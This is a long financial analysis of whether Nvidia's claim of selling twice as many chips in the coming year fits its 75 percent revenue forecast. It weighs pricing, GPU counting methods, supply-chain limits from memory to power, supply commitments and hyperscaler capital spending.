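Nvidia's average price can change even if its price list doesn't, because customers may buy a different mix of products. The revenue forecast also covers the whole company, and data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia reported for the third quarter. If other revenue stayed flat, data-centre revenue would have to grow about 81 percent for the total to grow 75 percent. If data-centre chip sales doubled, the average price would then have to fall by about 10 percent. That is a smaller fall than the company-wide figures imply, but Nvidia's prices are going up.

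### Higher prices and more revenue per gigawatt

In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, so they will apply to almost exactly the year she was forecasting. The size of the increase is less certain, because the figure of about 15 percent comes from Birmingham's note, which Gerut quoted, and not from Nvidia. On the call, Rasgon assumed that some of the 70 percent growth came from pricing, but Huang didn't say how much when he answered.

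Nvidia's forecast for its profit margins also makes a lower average price unlikely. Its gross margin was 75 percent in the second quarter, so a chip sold for $100 cost $25 to make and deliver. Kress expected the margin to settle at 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028. If Nvidia sold twice as many chips and revenue grew 75 percent, the average price would fall from $100 to $87.50, and a margin of 72.5 percent would leave about $24 for costs. The average chip would have to cost 4 percent less to make in a year when Nvidia expects to pay more for memory. That could happen only if Nvidia sold a much larger share of chips that are cheap to produce.

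The new platform also brings in more revenue per gigawatt than the old one. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The industry measures data centres in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. Kress put Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

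The $40 billion covers much more than GPUs. Kress's list included Vera central processors, the links between GPUs, the network between racks, and especially fast token-producing processors from Nvidia's partnership with the chip company Groq. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt of data centre at about $60 billion, so Nvidia would receive about two-thirds of it. The rest presumably pays for things like land, buildings, power and cooling.

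If Nvidia sold only Blackwell this year and only Vera Rubin next year, 75 percent more revenue would equip 9 percent more gigawatts of data centres (1.75 × 25 ÷ 40 = 1.09). The real change will be less abrupt, because Vera Rubin is already on sale and Nvidia will still sell Blackwell next year. The $40 billion is also closer to a maximum than an average. Huang said that the "vast majority" of data centres would use Vera Rubin without the Groq processors, so many customers will buy less than the full set.

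Duprey wrote that Vera Rubin was driving the doubling and cited the rise in revenue per gigawatt from $25 billion to $40 billion. That rise helps explain why revenue might grow quickly, but it makes a doubling of chips harder to reconcile with the revenue forecast, because Nvidia would need to supply fewer gigawatts to reach the same total.

### The forecasts in dollars

NVIDIA's fiscal 2027 revenue comes to $423.6 billion, including the $81.6 billion reported for the first quarter and the $130 billion forecast for the fourth. The fourth-quarter forecast is plus or minus 3 percent, which is why the figures below are ranges.

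| Growth in fiscal 2028 | Revenue | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | $720 billion | $714–727 billion |
| 75 percent | $741 billion | $735–748 billion |
| 100 percent | $847 billion | $840–855 billion |

The totals published in August for 70 percent growth, which ranged from $673 billion to $700 billion, were below the table's $720 billion because they started from lower estimates of fiscal 2027 revenue. Revenue from the first two quarters plus Nvidia's third-quarter forecast came to about $286 billion. Dividing $673 billion by 1.7 gives about $396 billion for fiscal 2027, which leaves $110 billion for the fourth quarter, barely more than the third. Gerut's upper figure of $700 billion leaves $126 billion.

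Nvidia's own November forecast for the fourth quarter was higher than both. According to EconoTimes, Kress confirmed on 1 December that the 75 percent applies to this higher starting point.

The extra week in fiscal 2027 adds about $9 billion in revenue at the forecast rate of sales. It can't explain why chip sales would grow faster than revenue, because it adds to both.

### What Nvidia counts as a GPU

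The main part of a chip is a rectangle of silicon called a die. A Blackwell GPU has two large dies in one package, joined so closely that software can treat them as a single processor. Nvidia can therefore count the package as one GPU or two.

Nvidia has counted both packages and dies. When it introduced Blackwell in 2024, it counted packages and called a rack with 72 of them the NVL72. In March 2025, Huang said this had been a mistake and that Nvidia would count dies from Rubin onwards, so a Vera Rubin rack with 72 packages became the NVL144. In January 2026, Nvidia went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack the Vera Rubin NVL72, the name it still used in its November results.

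Huang's October 2025 figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counted dies, as Nvidia did then, so it equals about 3 million packages. Comparing the 6 million with a later count of packages would make the ratio between the two years half what it should be.

Nvidia gave other GPU numbers on the August call without saying whether it was counting packages or dies. Kress said that a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio, which OpenAI will use, could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, or 204 kilowatts for a rack of 72. If she had been counting dies, the same rack would need 408 kilowatts, roughly three times what a Blackwell rack draws, so she was almost certainly counting packages.

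Rubin also has two dies per package, so counting dies or packages gives the same growth as long as Nvidia counts the same way in both years. Comparing packages in 2026 with dies in 2027 would show a doubling even if sales were flat, but there is no sign that Huang did this. In 2025 Nvidia announced a later version, Rubin Ultra, with four dies per package, which would raise the die count faster than the package count. Nvidia planned it for the second half of 2027, too late to have much effect on the year's total.

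### A rough estimate of shipments

Without published unit sales, outsiders have to estimate shipments from revenue and an assumed price. Nvidia's own statements are enough for a rough attempt.

A reasonable estimate for Blackwell is $50,000 of revenue per package. In October 2025, Huang forecast sales of about 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, worth about $500 billion, through the end of 2026. He was counting each die as a GPU, so that comes to $25,000 per die, or $50,000 for a package of two. The estimate for Vera Rubin, based on the Ohio site, is much higher. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 4.25 gigawatts would bring in $170 billion, or about $113,000 for each of the 1.5 million packages. Both estimates include the other equipment that Nvidia sells with the GPUs.

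Data-centre revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $393 billion if data centres make up the same share of sales in the fourth quarter as in the third. Vera Rubin provided none of that revenue in the first half of the year, but Kress expected it to provide about 20 percent in the third quarter and more after that. The table uses an assumed Vera Rubin share of one-fifth of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027 and four-fifths in fiscal 2028.

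| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028, with 75 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $393 billion | $687 billion |
| Blackwell packages | 6.3 million | 2.7 million |
| Vera Rubin packages | 0.7 million | 4.9 million |
| All GPU packages | 7.0 million | 7.6 million |

On these assumptions, the number of GPUs would rise by only about 9 percent. The estimate depends heavily on the price of Vera Rubin, and $113,000 is probably too high because many customers won't buy everything on Kress's list. At $75,000 per package, the number of GPUs would rise by almost 40 percent. If Nvidia sold 14 million packages, twice the total for fiscal 2027, it would receive an average of about $49,000 for each. Vera Rubin would then have to cost about the same as Blackwell, but Nvidia has told investors to expect much more revenue from it.

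The estimate could be wrong by a million packages or more in either year. Even so, only a large error in the price would turn growth of 9 or 40 percent into a doubling.

### What Huang could have meant

Huang may have been talking about demand, as Kress was when she spoke of a doubling in August. An executive who had spent weeks explaining that demand was growing 100 percent could easily have shortened that to selling twice as many chips. But Kress was describing growth in revenue. If prices rise by 15 percent, demand that doubles in dollars means only 74 percent more chips, so Huang would have used "chips" loosely and also left out the shortage.

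He could also have meant that sales would double in dollars. That would have put fiscal 2028 revenue at about $847 billion, an unannounced increase of over $100 billion from the guidance Nvidia had published only three weeks before. Investors evidently didn't understand it that way, since Nvidia's shares rose less than those of other chip companies that day.

The difference between calendar and fiscal years is too small to explain the gap. Switching to calendar years replaces the January at the end of each period with the one a year earlier. If sales rise steadily through fiscal 2028, the switch lowers both years' revenue by about 4 percent and leaves the growth rate near 75 percent.

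The two figures fit together better if "the coming year" literally means the next four quarters. Nvidia's revenue was about $303 billion in the four quarters to July 2026. With steady growth towards its fiscal 2028 target, the next four would bring in about $566 billion, or 87 percent more. Twice as many chips would produce that revenue if the average price fell by only 6 or 7 percent. But the fuller CNBC quotation compares next year with this year, and evidence of any price fall is still hard to find.

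A wider definition of "chips" could make the statement literally true. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 GPUs at $50,000 each and 100 other data-centre chips at $5,000 each. The next year it sells 110 GPUs at $75,000 and 290 of the other chips, still at $5,000. It has sold twice as many chips for 76 percent more revenue. The number of GPUs grew by only 10 percent and their price rose by half, but the average price per chip fell because most of the extra chips were the $5,000 kind.

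Something like this is happening at Nvidia, though perhaps on a smaller scale. Kress expected revenue from central processors to more than double in fiscal 2028. Nvidia now sells Vera on its own as well as alongside Rubin, and it planned to begin volume shipments of its Groq racks in the third quarter of fiscal 2027. But the example requires sales of the cheaper chips to almost triple, which Nvidia hasn't forecast.

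Counting every chip Nvidia makes would do less to reconcile the two figures, because the total would include gaming chips. In the March keynote transcribed in NVIDIA (2026), Huang described an installed base of "hundreds of millions of GPUs and computing systems" built up over 20 years. That averages at least 10 million a year, more than the estimated 7 million AI packages in fiscal 2027. Chips for games and other consumer products would therefore make up a large part of the total, and their sales would also have to grow very quickly for the total to double.

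Huang was most likely repeating the August claim about demand in simpler words. He may have meant that sales of all data-centre chips will double, but nothing in his reported words suggests he was including processors other than GPUs. If he did mean GPUs, and the average price also rose by 15 percent, Nvidia's revenue would grow by 130 percent to about $974 billion. Suppliers that Nvidia describes as already working at full capacity would then have to support about $230 billion more revenue than it has told investors to expect.

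## Whether the chips can be made

Nvidia's suppliers can probably support revenue growth of 70 to 75 percent in fiscal 2028. They seem unable to make twice as many GPUs, because memory is scarce and many of the production lines Nvidia is paying for won't open until 2028 or later.

### From wafer to rack

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which it then cuts into individual chips, or dies. This takes several months. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. They stack memory chips and connect the layers vertically, so that a GPU can read data from the stack much faster than from ordinary memory.

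Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, places the GPU's dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring. This layer sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. Other companies test the packages, and manufacturers such as Foxconn build them into boards and racks.

A GPU needs every one of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many GPUs Nvidia can sell. If TSMC makes processors for 200 GPUs and the memory makers deliver stacks for 150, Nvidia can sell 150. The table shows the expansion plans from NVIDIA's 17 November release (NVIDIA, 2026), which also covers deals from July and October.

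| Step | Suppliers | Planned expansion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | No figure | No date |
| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | 2.5-fold in total | Over three years |
| Substrates | Kinsus | More than 3.5-fold for Nvidia | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor | Agreements worth nearly $3 billion | Multi-year |
| Advanced packaging | SPIL | Multibillion-dollar funding from Nvidia | By mid-2029 |
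| Testing | KYEC | Doubling | From 2026 to 2027 |
| Optical engines | SPIL | 15-fold | By mid-2027 |
| Racks and boards | Foxconn | No figure | No date |

Only testing and optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light for network links, will at least double by 2027, and neither makes up for a shortage of processors or memory. If 2.5-fold means 2.5 times today's level, and capacity grows at a steady rate, substrate capacity would grow about 36 percent a year. That covers most of the 9 to 40 percent range of GPU growth estimated from Nvidia's revenue forecast, but is well short of a doubling. Kinsus will add to the total, but Nvidia expects the new plant to start production only in the second half of 2027 and to add capacity a year later.

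The suppliers' statements are mostly vague. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said working closely with Nvidia lets TSMC plan for future needs and prepare its factories. Young Liu, Foxconn's chairman, said Foxconn was "well-positioned" for the increase in volume. Neither gave a quantity, and both were quoted in Nvidia's press release, where suppliers rarely criticize such a big customer. Kevin Engel, Amkor's chief executive, was a little more informative, saying the agreements would serve "multiple generations of AI platforms". This suggests that much of the money is for products after Vera Rubin.

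*Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports a similar timetable for the October deals, with the extra supply arriving from 2027 through 2028. Nvidia's willingness to pay for new production lines is good evidence that it expects to keep growing, but lines that open in 2028 can't add to sales in 2027.

### Why memory is probably the tightest step

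When an analyst asked on the August call what the key constraint was, Huang said the whole supply chain was running at full capacity and didn't single out one part. Prices suggest that the main constraint is memory. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She was explaining why margins would fall rather than what limited sales, but she did describe memory as scarce. She said Nvidia was working with all three major memory makers to increase capacity, but gave no volumes or dates.

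The memory shortage has also affected ordinary computers. Consumer PC sales slowed in the quarter to July, and NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes this partly to high memory prices. HBM and PC memory are made from similar wafers, so a manufacturer that makes more of one has less capacity for the other. New memory factories usually take two years or more to build, which leaves little time to add capacity for 2027.

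Nvidia can still increase its memory supply faster than the industry grows by taking a larger share. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) reports that most of Nvidia's August supply commitments came from long-term contracts with memory makers including Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Those contracts put Nvidia ahead of buyers without them. But if the memory makers caught up with demand, Nvidia might soon be limited by something else, plausibly substrates.

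### What the supply commitments cover

Nvidia's supply commitments, which cover manufacturing capacity as well as parts, rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion on 25 October. Kress said in August that they were part of the reason for her confidence in Nvidia's growth. The July total was due over several years:

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
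| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

About $100 billion of the $279 billion was for the period after January 2028, so that portion is of little help in estimating how many chips Nvidia can sell in 2027.

The total can grow because parts cost more, because Nvidia is buying more of them each year, or because its contracts last longer. Nvidia said only that the increase to $279 billion was "primarily related to the procurement of memory". It didn't separate price from volume, and as of 1 December it hadn't filed its full report for the October quarter.

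Higher prices alone probably don't explain the growth in Nvidia's commitments. If volumes and contract lengths hadn't changed, prices would have had to rise 2.3-fold from April to July and 3.3-fold from April to October. If Nvidia had bought only memory and memory prices had doubled, the April commitments would have grown to just $238 billion. At least $41 billion of the increase from April to July would then have come from more parts or longer contracts. The real amount could be much larger, especially if Nvidia's older contracts had fixed prices.

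The October deals with packaging, substrate and testing companies probably explain only part of the second increase. Six deals at $5 billion each would account for $30 billion of the $111 billion increase.

In July, Nvidia had not yet secured all the supply it would need for revenue to grow 75 percent in fiscal 2028. It had $32 billion of inventory and $179 billion of supply commitments due by January 2028. The products it sells in the second half of fiscal 2027 should cost about $66 billion to make, leaving about $145 billion of supply for fiscal 2028. With 75 percent growth and a gross margin of 72.5 percent, that year's products would cost $204 billion, about $59 billion more than the remaining supply.

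Nvidia has since signed many more contracts. If it paid half of the $92 billion during the third quarter, it must have made about $157 billion of new commitments for the total to reach $390 billion. The table shows how much of that would have to be for fiscal 2028.

| Outcome in fiscal 2028 | Cost of products | Share of new commitments needed that year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 75 percent | $204 billion | 38 percent |
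| Revenue doubles | $233 billion | 56 percent |
| GPU sales double and prices rise 15 percent | $268 billion | 79 percent |

In July, 31 percent of all supply commitments were for fiscal 2028, so 38 percent of the new ones seems achievable. But 79 percent would be surprising, because so many of the new deals run into 2028 and 2029. The comparison is rough, since some commitments pay for factory capacity instead of parts, and Nvidia can still place orders at shorter notice. It makes a doubling of GPUs look unlikely but doesn't rule out a doubling of revenue.

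### Margins and price rises

Memory costs affect Nvidia's profits before its price increases do. Kress forecast in August that gross margin would fall from 75 percent to 74 percent in the third quarter and to a low of 71 to 72 percent in the fourth, then settle at 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028. The third-quarter margin was 74.8 percent, perhaps because Nvidia was still using memory it had bought at lower prices.

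Suppose a product sold for $100 in the summer and cost $25 to make. A 71.5 percent margin at the same price means the cost has risen to $28.50. If Nvidia then charges $115 and earns a 72.5 percent margin, the cost must be about $31.60, 26 percent more than in the summer. Without the price increase, the margin would fall to about 68 percent.

Gross profit on the product would rise from $75 to about $83, even though the margin is lower. This doesn't fit well with Birmingham's view that the 15 percent increase merely passes on the cost of memory, because a much smaller increase would cover that cost. Either Nvidia is using the shortage to earn more on each product, or the 15 percent applies to only some products.

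Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* supports the second explanation, since it reports that customers had been told of AI server price increases above 15 percent "in some cases". The average increase across Nvidia's products could therefore be well below 15 percent. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links rising costs to a revised pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. Customers seem willing to pay the higher prices for now.

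### The Vera Rubin ramp

Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August. Shilov reports that the platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, close to the 20 percent of data-centre revenue that Kress had forecast. At $75,000 to $113,000 per GPU, the range used for the earlier shipment estimate, that revenue represents about 180,000 to 270,000 GPUs, or 2,500 to 3,700 racks. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

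Vera Rubin had a strong start, but if it is to provide four-fifths of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2028, its sales will have to average about $137 billion a quarter, nearly seven times the first-quarter figure.

A delay would therefore reduce revenue considerably. To reach about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, Nvidia's revenue would have to grow by almost 15 percent each quarter from the $130 billion forecast for the last quarter of fiscal 2027. If that growth started three months late and revenue stayed at $130 billion in the meantime, fiscal 2028 revenue would be about $646 billion, and annual growth would be about 52 percent instead of 75 percent. A one-month delay would reduce annual growth to about 67 percent.

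Nvidia could make up some of the loss by selling more Blackwell, if it had ordered the wafers and memory months earlier. Blackwell brings in less revenue per GPU, so the delay would probably reduce revenue more than the number of chips sold. Nvidia had such a delay in 2024, when it had to alter Blackwell to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Kerravala reports that Nvidia still plans to launch Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027, which would mean another changeover.

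### Power and finished buildings

Customers also need somewhere to install the chips. They often have to secure sites two or three years ahead, so most of the sites for 2027 should already be under construction.

The revenue and power figures Nvidia has given imply about 2 kilowatts of data-centre capacity per Blackwell GPU and 2.8 kilowatts per Vera Rubin GPU. The table applies these per-GPU figures to the shipment estimates.

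| Period and assumption | GPUs | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | About 7 million | About 15 gigawatts |
| Fiscal 2028, revenue up 75 percent, Vera Rubin at $113,000 | 7.6 million | 19 gigawatts |
| Fiscal 2028, revenue up 75 percent, Vera Rubin at $75,000 | 10.1 million | 26 gigawatts |
| Fiscal 2028, twice as many GPUs | 14 million | 37 gigawatts |

Twice as many GPUs would need about two and a half times as much power as this year's, because each new GPU uses more. The industry would have to find sites for 37 gigawatts in one year. By comparison, Kress expected neoclouds to add about 5 gigawatts in 2026, taking their total to 8.

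Replacing old chips would free some power, but customers have little reason to retire them while rents for Hopper chips are rising. The largest new sites will also open too late for 2027. Nvidia doesn't expect the first data centres at OpenAI's 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio to be ready until fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028.

Even 19 to 26 gigawatts is a lot, which somewhat supports West's view that powered land is now the main constraint. A late connection to the grid doesn't immediately reduce Nvidia's sales, but a customer with racks waiting in a warehouse will probably delay its next order. Memory probably matters more than power for Nvidia's sales in early 2027, but that may reverse by the end of the year.

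### How much growth suppliers can support

The forecast of 75 percent revenue growth fits the evidence fairly well. Nvidia has most of the parts under contract, Vera Rubin started on time, and because prices are higher, the company needs far less than 75 percent more GPUs. The forecast may even be low, since third-quarter revenue was 7 percent above Nvidia's own forecast. If Nvidia beat its fiscal 2028 forecast by the same percentage, revenue would grow by about 88 percent.

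That still falls short of doubling revenue, which would need more memory and no serious delay to Vera Rubin. Doubling the number of GPUs is much less likely. Nvidia would have to overcome the limits on memory, substrates and power at once, and it has told investors to expect supply to remain a bottleneck that year. If Huang was counting every data-centre chip, cheaper processors and network chips could bring the total closer to double, but they also need wafers and packaging.

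### If Nvidia can't sell what it has ordered

Long-term contracts protect Nvidia during a shortage but expose it to losses if demand falls. The $390 billion of commitments is almost twice the likely cost of making its products in all of fiscal 2028. If demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it no longer needed, renegotiate the contracts or pay to cancel them. Accounting rules would also require it to write down inventory it couldn't sell for at least what it cost.

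This happened on a small scale in 2025, when new US export rules stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments, equal to about 10 percent of the quarter's revenue, and its gross margin fell to about 61 percent. A loss equal to one-fifth of today's supply commitments would be $78 billion, slightly more than Nvidia's operating profit in the October quarter.

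Memory is less specialized than the H20, so Nvidia could use some of it in later products or sell it to others. But if AI spending fell, other companies would also have too much memory, and its price would drop just as Nvidia needed to sell. Rivals without long contracts could then buy memory for less. The commitments due in 2028 and later are the riskiest, because Nvidia made them without knowing how much customers will be able to spend then.

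## Whether hyperscaler spending can support the forecast

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta all plan large budgets for AI data centres, but those budgets probably won't grow by 75 percent in 2027, which is how fast Nvidia expects its revenue to grow. Nvidia can still reach its forecast if it gets a larger share of those budgets or if its other customers more than double their purchases. These four companies can probably raise the cash for 2027, but it is much less certain that they can keep increasing their spending for several years after that.

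### What the companies plan to spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the forecasts in the table from the companies' October results. All the figures are for calendar years. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figure combines quarters from two financial years. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the 2026 forecast for the calendar year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

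| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Comment on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $130 billion | About $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | About $91 billion | $195–205 billion | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | About $118 billion | About $170 billion | No figure |
| Meta | About $72 billion | $135–145 billion | No figure |
| Total | About $411 billion | $720–740 billion | |

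The totals here exclude Oracle, which is also a large buyer but has a much smaller budget and a financial year that ends in May. It spent about $21 billion in fiscal 2025 and in December 2025 forecast about $50 billion for fiscal 2026.

The four companies' spending will grow by about 78 percent in 2026, roughly the growth Nvidia forecasts for itself next year. Their growth in 2027 will probably be slower. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a total of $1 trillion, 37 percent more than in 2026. Analysts expect somewhat faster growth. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites Otto's figures for spending on technology infrastructure, which rise 52 percent, from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Otto's 2026 total is higher than the four companies' combined spending, so she must be counting others too, and her growth rate is more useful here than her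 dollar figures.

The forecasts for 2026 also imply that spending will level off at the end of the year. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies spent over $515 billion in the first three quarters, including over $210 billion in the third, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth. If they kept spending $215 billion a quarter, the total for 2027 would be $860 billion, only 18 percent more than in 2026. The fourth-quarter figure may be higher, because Fitzgerald's count of Amazon's spending includes finance leases (long leases that accountants treat as purchases), while Amazon's forecast covers only cash.

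Forecasts of these budgets have usually been too low. In January the companies' plans for 2026 added up to a little over $640 billion, about 12 percent less than they now expect to spend. Newsday reported after Meta's third-quarter 2025 results that analysts had expected the company to spend $97 billion in 2026. Meta now plans to spend about $140 billion. If Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027 is also 12 percent too low, spending would reach about $1.14 trillion, and its growth would be close to the growth that analysts expect.

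### How the money reaches Nvidia

Only part of a hyperscaler's capital spending pays for chips. Alphabet said that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centres. Microsoft said in January 2026 that about two-thirds of its capital spending went to short-lived assets such as GPUs and other processors. Amazon also spends on warehouses and delivery, and its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the quarter.

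NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers. That is about 29 percent of what the four companies spent in the quarter to September. If all of them divide their data-centre budgets as Alphabet does, each $100 they spent went roughly as follows:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon's spending outside AWS | $13 |
| Data-centre buildings, power and cooling | $30 |
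| Nvidia | $29 |
| Other computing equipment | $28 |

The last row covers AMD's chips, the hyperscalers' own chips, ordinary processors, storage, memory and other companies' networking equipment. Nvidia's price includes the high-bandwidth memory on its GPUs, so some of its $29 goes to the memory makers. Nvidia's share is probably slightly overstated, because its hyperscale revenue may include sales to Oracle and others outside the four.

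Hyperscalers' payments also come at different times from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia often delivers chips to a manufacturer, which builds the servers and bills the hyperscaler. The hyperscaler may pay weeks or months after Nvidia has booked the sale, though it will have started paying for the data center building long before.

Suppose a company starts building a one-gigawatt data centre in 2026 for $60 billion, the cost Huang gave in August. It spends $20 billion on the site, half in 2026 and half in 2027, and buys $40 billion of Nvidia equipment in late 2027. Nvidia then gets none of the $10 billion the company spends in 2026 and $40 billion of the $50 billion it spends in 2027. Nvidia's sales can therefore grow faster than its customers' budgets while those customers fill buildings they have already paid for. The effect is weaker if the same customers are also starting even more buildings for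 2028 and 2029.

### What 75 and 100 percent growth would require

Hyperscalers should provide about $215 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2027 if they account for 55 percent of the $393 billion estimated earlier for its data-centre business. In fiscal 2028, growth of 75 percent would raise that to $376 billion, an average of $94 billion a quarter, and growth of 100 percent would raise it to $430 billion, or about $108 billion a quarter. Hyperscalers provided $60.1 billion in the latest quarter.

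The table shows what share of the four companies' capital spending Nvidia would need, compared with 29 percent now.

| Growth in their budgets in 2027 | Total budget | Share needed for 75 percent growth | Share needed for 100 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 percent (spending levels off) | $860 billion | 44 percent | 50 percent |
| 37 percent (Fitzgerald) | $1.00 trillion | 38 percent | 43 percent |
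| 52 percent (analysts' growth rate) | $1.11 trillion | 34 percent | 39 percent |
| 75 percent | $1.28 trillion | 29 percent | 34 percent |

Vera Rubin could raise Nvidia's share of data centre spending. If everything else in a one-gigawatt data centre costs $20 billion, Nvidia's $25 billion of Blackwell equipment is 56 percent of the total, and its $40 billion of Vera Rubin equipment is 67 percent. A complete switch to Vera Rubin would raise Nvidia's share of the four companies' budgets from 29 to about 35 percent, just enough for 75 percent growth if budgets grow as fast as analysts expect. The switch won't be complete, so the actual increase will be smaller.

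If Nvidia's share of hyperscaler budgets stays at 29 percent, its revenue from hyperscalers will grow only as fast as those budgets. Its other data-centre customers, such as neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies, will then have to supply the rest of the forecast growth. The next table assumes that sales outside data centres stay flat.

| Growth in hyperscaler budgets | Growth needed from other data-centre customers for Nvidia to grow 75 percent | Nvidia's total growth if those customers only double their purchases |
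|---|---|---|
| 18 percent | 157 percent | 51 percent |
| 37 percent | 134 percent | 61 percent |
| 52 percent | 116 percent | 68 percent |

Huang said in August that revenue from these other customers was growing by 100 percent a year. If that continued and hyperscaler budgets grew by 52 percent, Nvidia's revenue would grow by 68 percent, very close to its original forecast. The extra five percentage points that Kress added in November would have to come from a larger share of hyperscaler budgets or from even faster growth elsewhere.

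Hyperscalers would find it much harder to pay for literally twice as many GPUs. With prices up 15 percent, Nvidia's revenue from them would have to reach about $495 billion, or 45 percent of a $1.11 trillion budget.

### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips

Nvidia's hyperscale customers are also its competitors. Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon designs Trainium, chips that do much the same work as Nvidia's GPUs. A hyperscaler that uses its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, but it has to pay for the design and adapt its software.

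These chips limit how much of a budget Nvidia can take. In the $100 example, Nvidia gets about half of the $57 spent on computing equipment. If budgets grew by 52 percent and Nvidia's hyperscale sales doubled, the money left for other equipment would not increase. That would be strange in a year when Google and Amazon want to use more of their own chips and ordinary memory is getting more expensive. If Nvidia's hyperscale sales grew by 75 percent instead, spending on other equipment could still rise by about a quarter. With the same sales growth but only 37 percent growth in budgets, it would fall slightly.

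Google is probably the most serious rival because it now sells TPUs to other companies as complete systems. Alphabet said these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue growth, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, and management said it was building stock to support TPU sales. The increase is about a third of Nvidia's $32 billion inventory in July. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs.

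Amazon said in February 2026 that Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor, were together bringing in over $10 billion a year. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue is running at about $240 billion a year. Comparing the two figures understates the computing power of Amazon's chips, because Amazon mostly rents them out and collects the money over several years, while Nvidia is paid for the whole machine at once.

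AMD sells its GPUs to the same customers as Nvidia but is far smaller. Its 2025 data-centre revenue, including ordinary server processors, was $16.6 billion. OpenAI has agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026. If AMD's revenue per gigawatt were close to Nvidia's, the first gigawatt would more than double AMD's data-centre business.

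While supply is short, a hyperscaler can buy every Nvidia GPU it is offered and still want more chips, so a TPU doesn't necessarily replace a GPU. Rival chips also need advanced memory and packaging, which are scarce for everyone. Those chips are a bigger threat to Nvidia once supply catches up and customers can choose. They may limit Nvidia's prices sooner, because every increase makes a hyperscaler's own chip look cheaper.

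### Amazon's 2 million GPUs

Amazon is using more of Nvidia's chips alongside its own, and Duprey reports 2 million additional GPUs for AWS. If AWS installs them at an even rate from September 2026 to January 2029, when Nvidia's fiscal 2029 ends, it will add about 830,000 a year, or 8 to 11 percent of the GPUs Nvidia might ship in fiscal 2028. If all 2 million were Vera Rubin GPUs, they would need about 5.6 gigawatts of power.

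At $75,000 each, the lower of the two Vera Rubin prices used earlier, the plan would be worth about $150 billion. Amazon would pay Nvidia about $62 billion a year, or 28 percent of its 2026 capital spending, which is close to the average for the four companies. (The value would be half as much in the unlikely case that the 2 million are dies, not packages.)

The plan is good evidence that Trainium won't push Nvidia out of AWS before 2029. It is weaker evidence of growth, because purchases spread evenly over the period would be no higher in 2028 than in 2027. Amazon could install more of the GPUs in 2027, but it would then need fewer in 2028 unless it ordered more.

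### Whether the hyperscalers can keep paying

Free cash flow is the money a business has left from its operations after capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the past year, down 70 percent from $209 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Chittum reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion over the past year.

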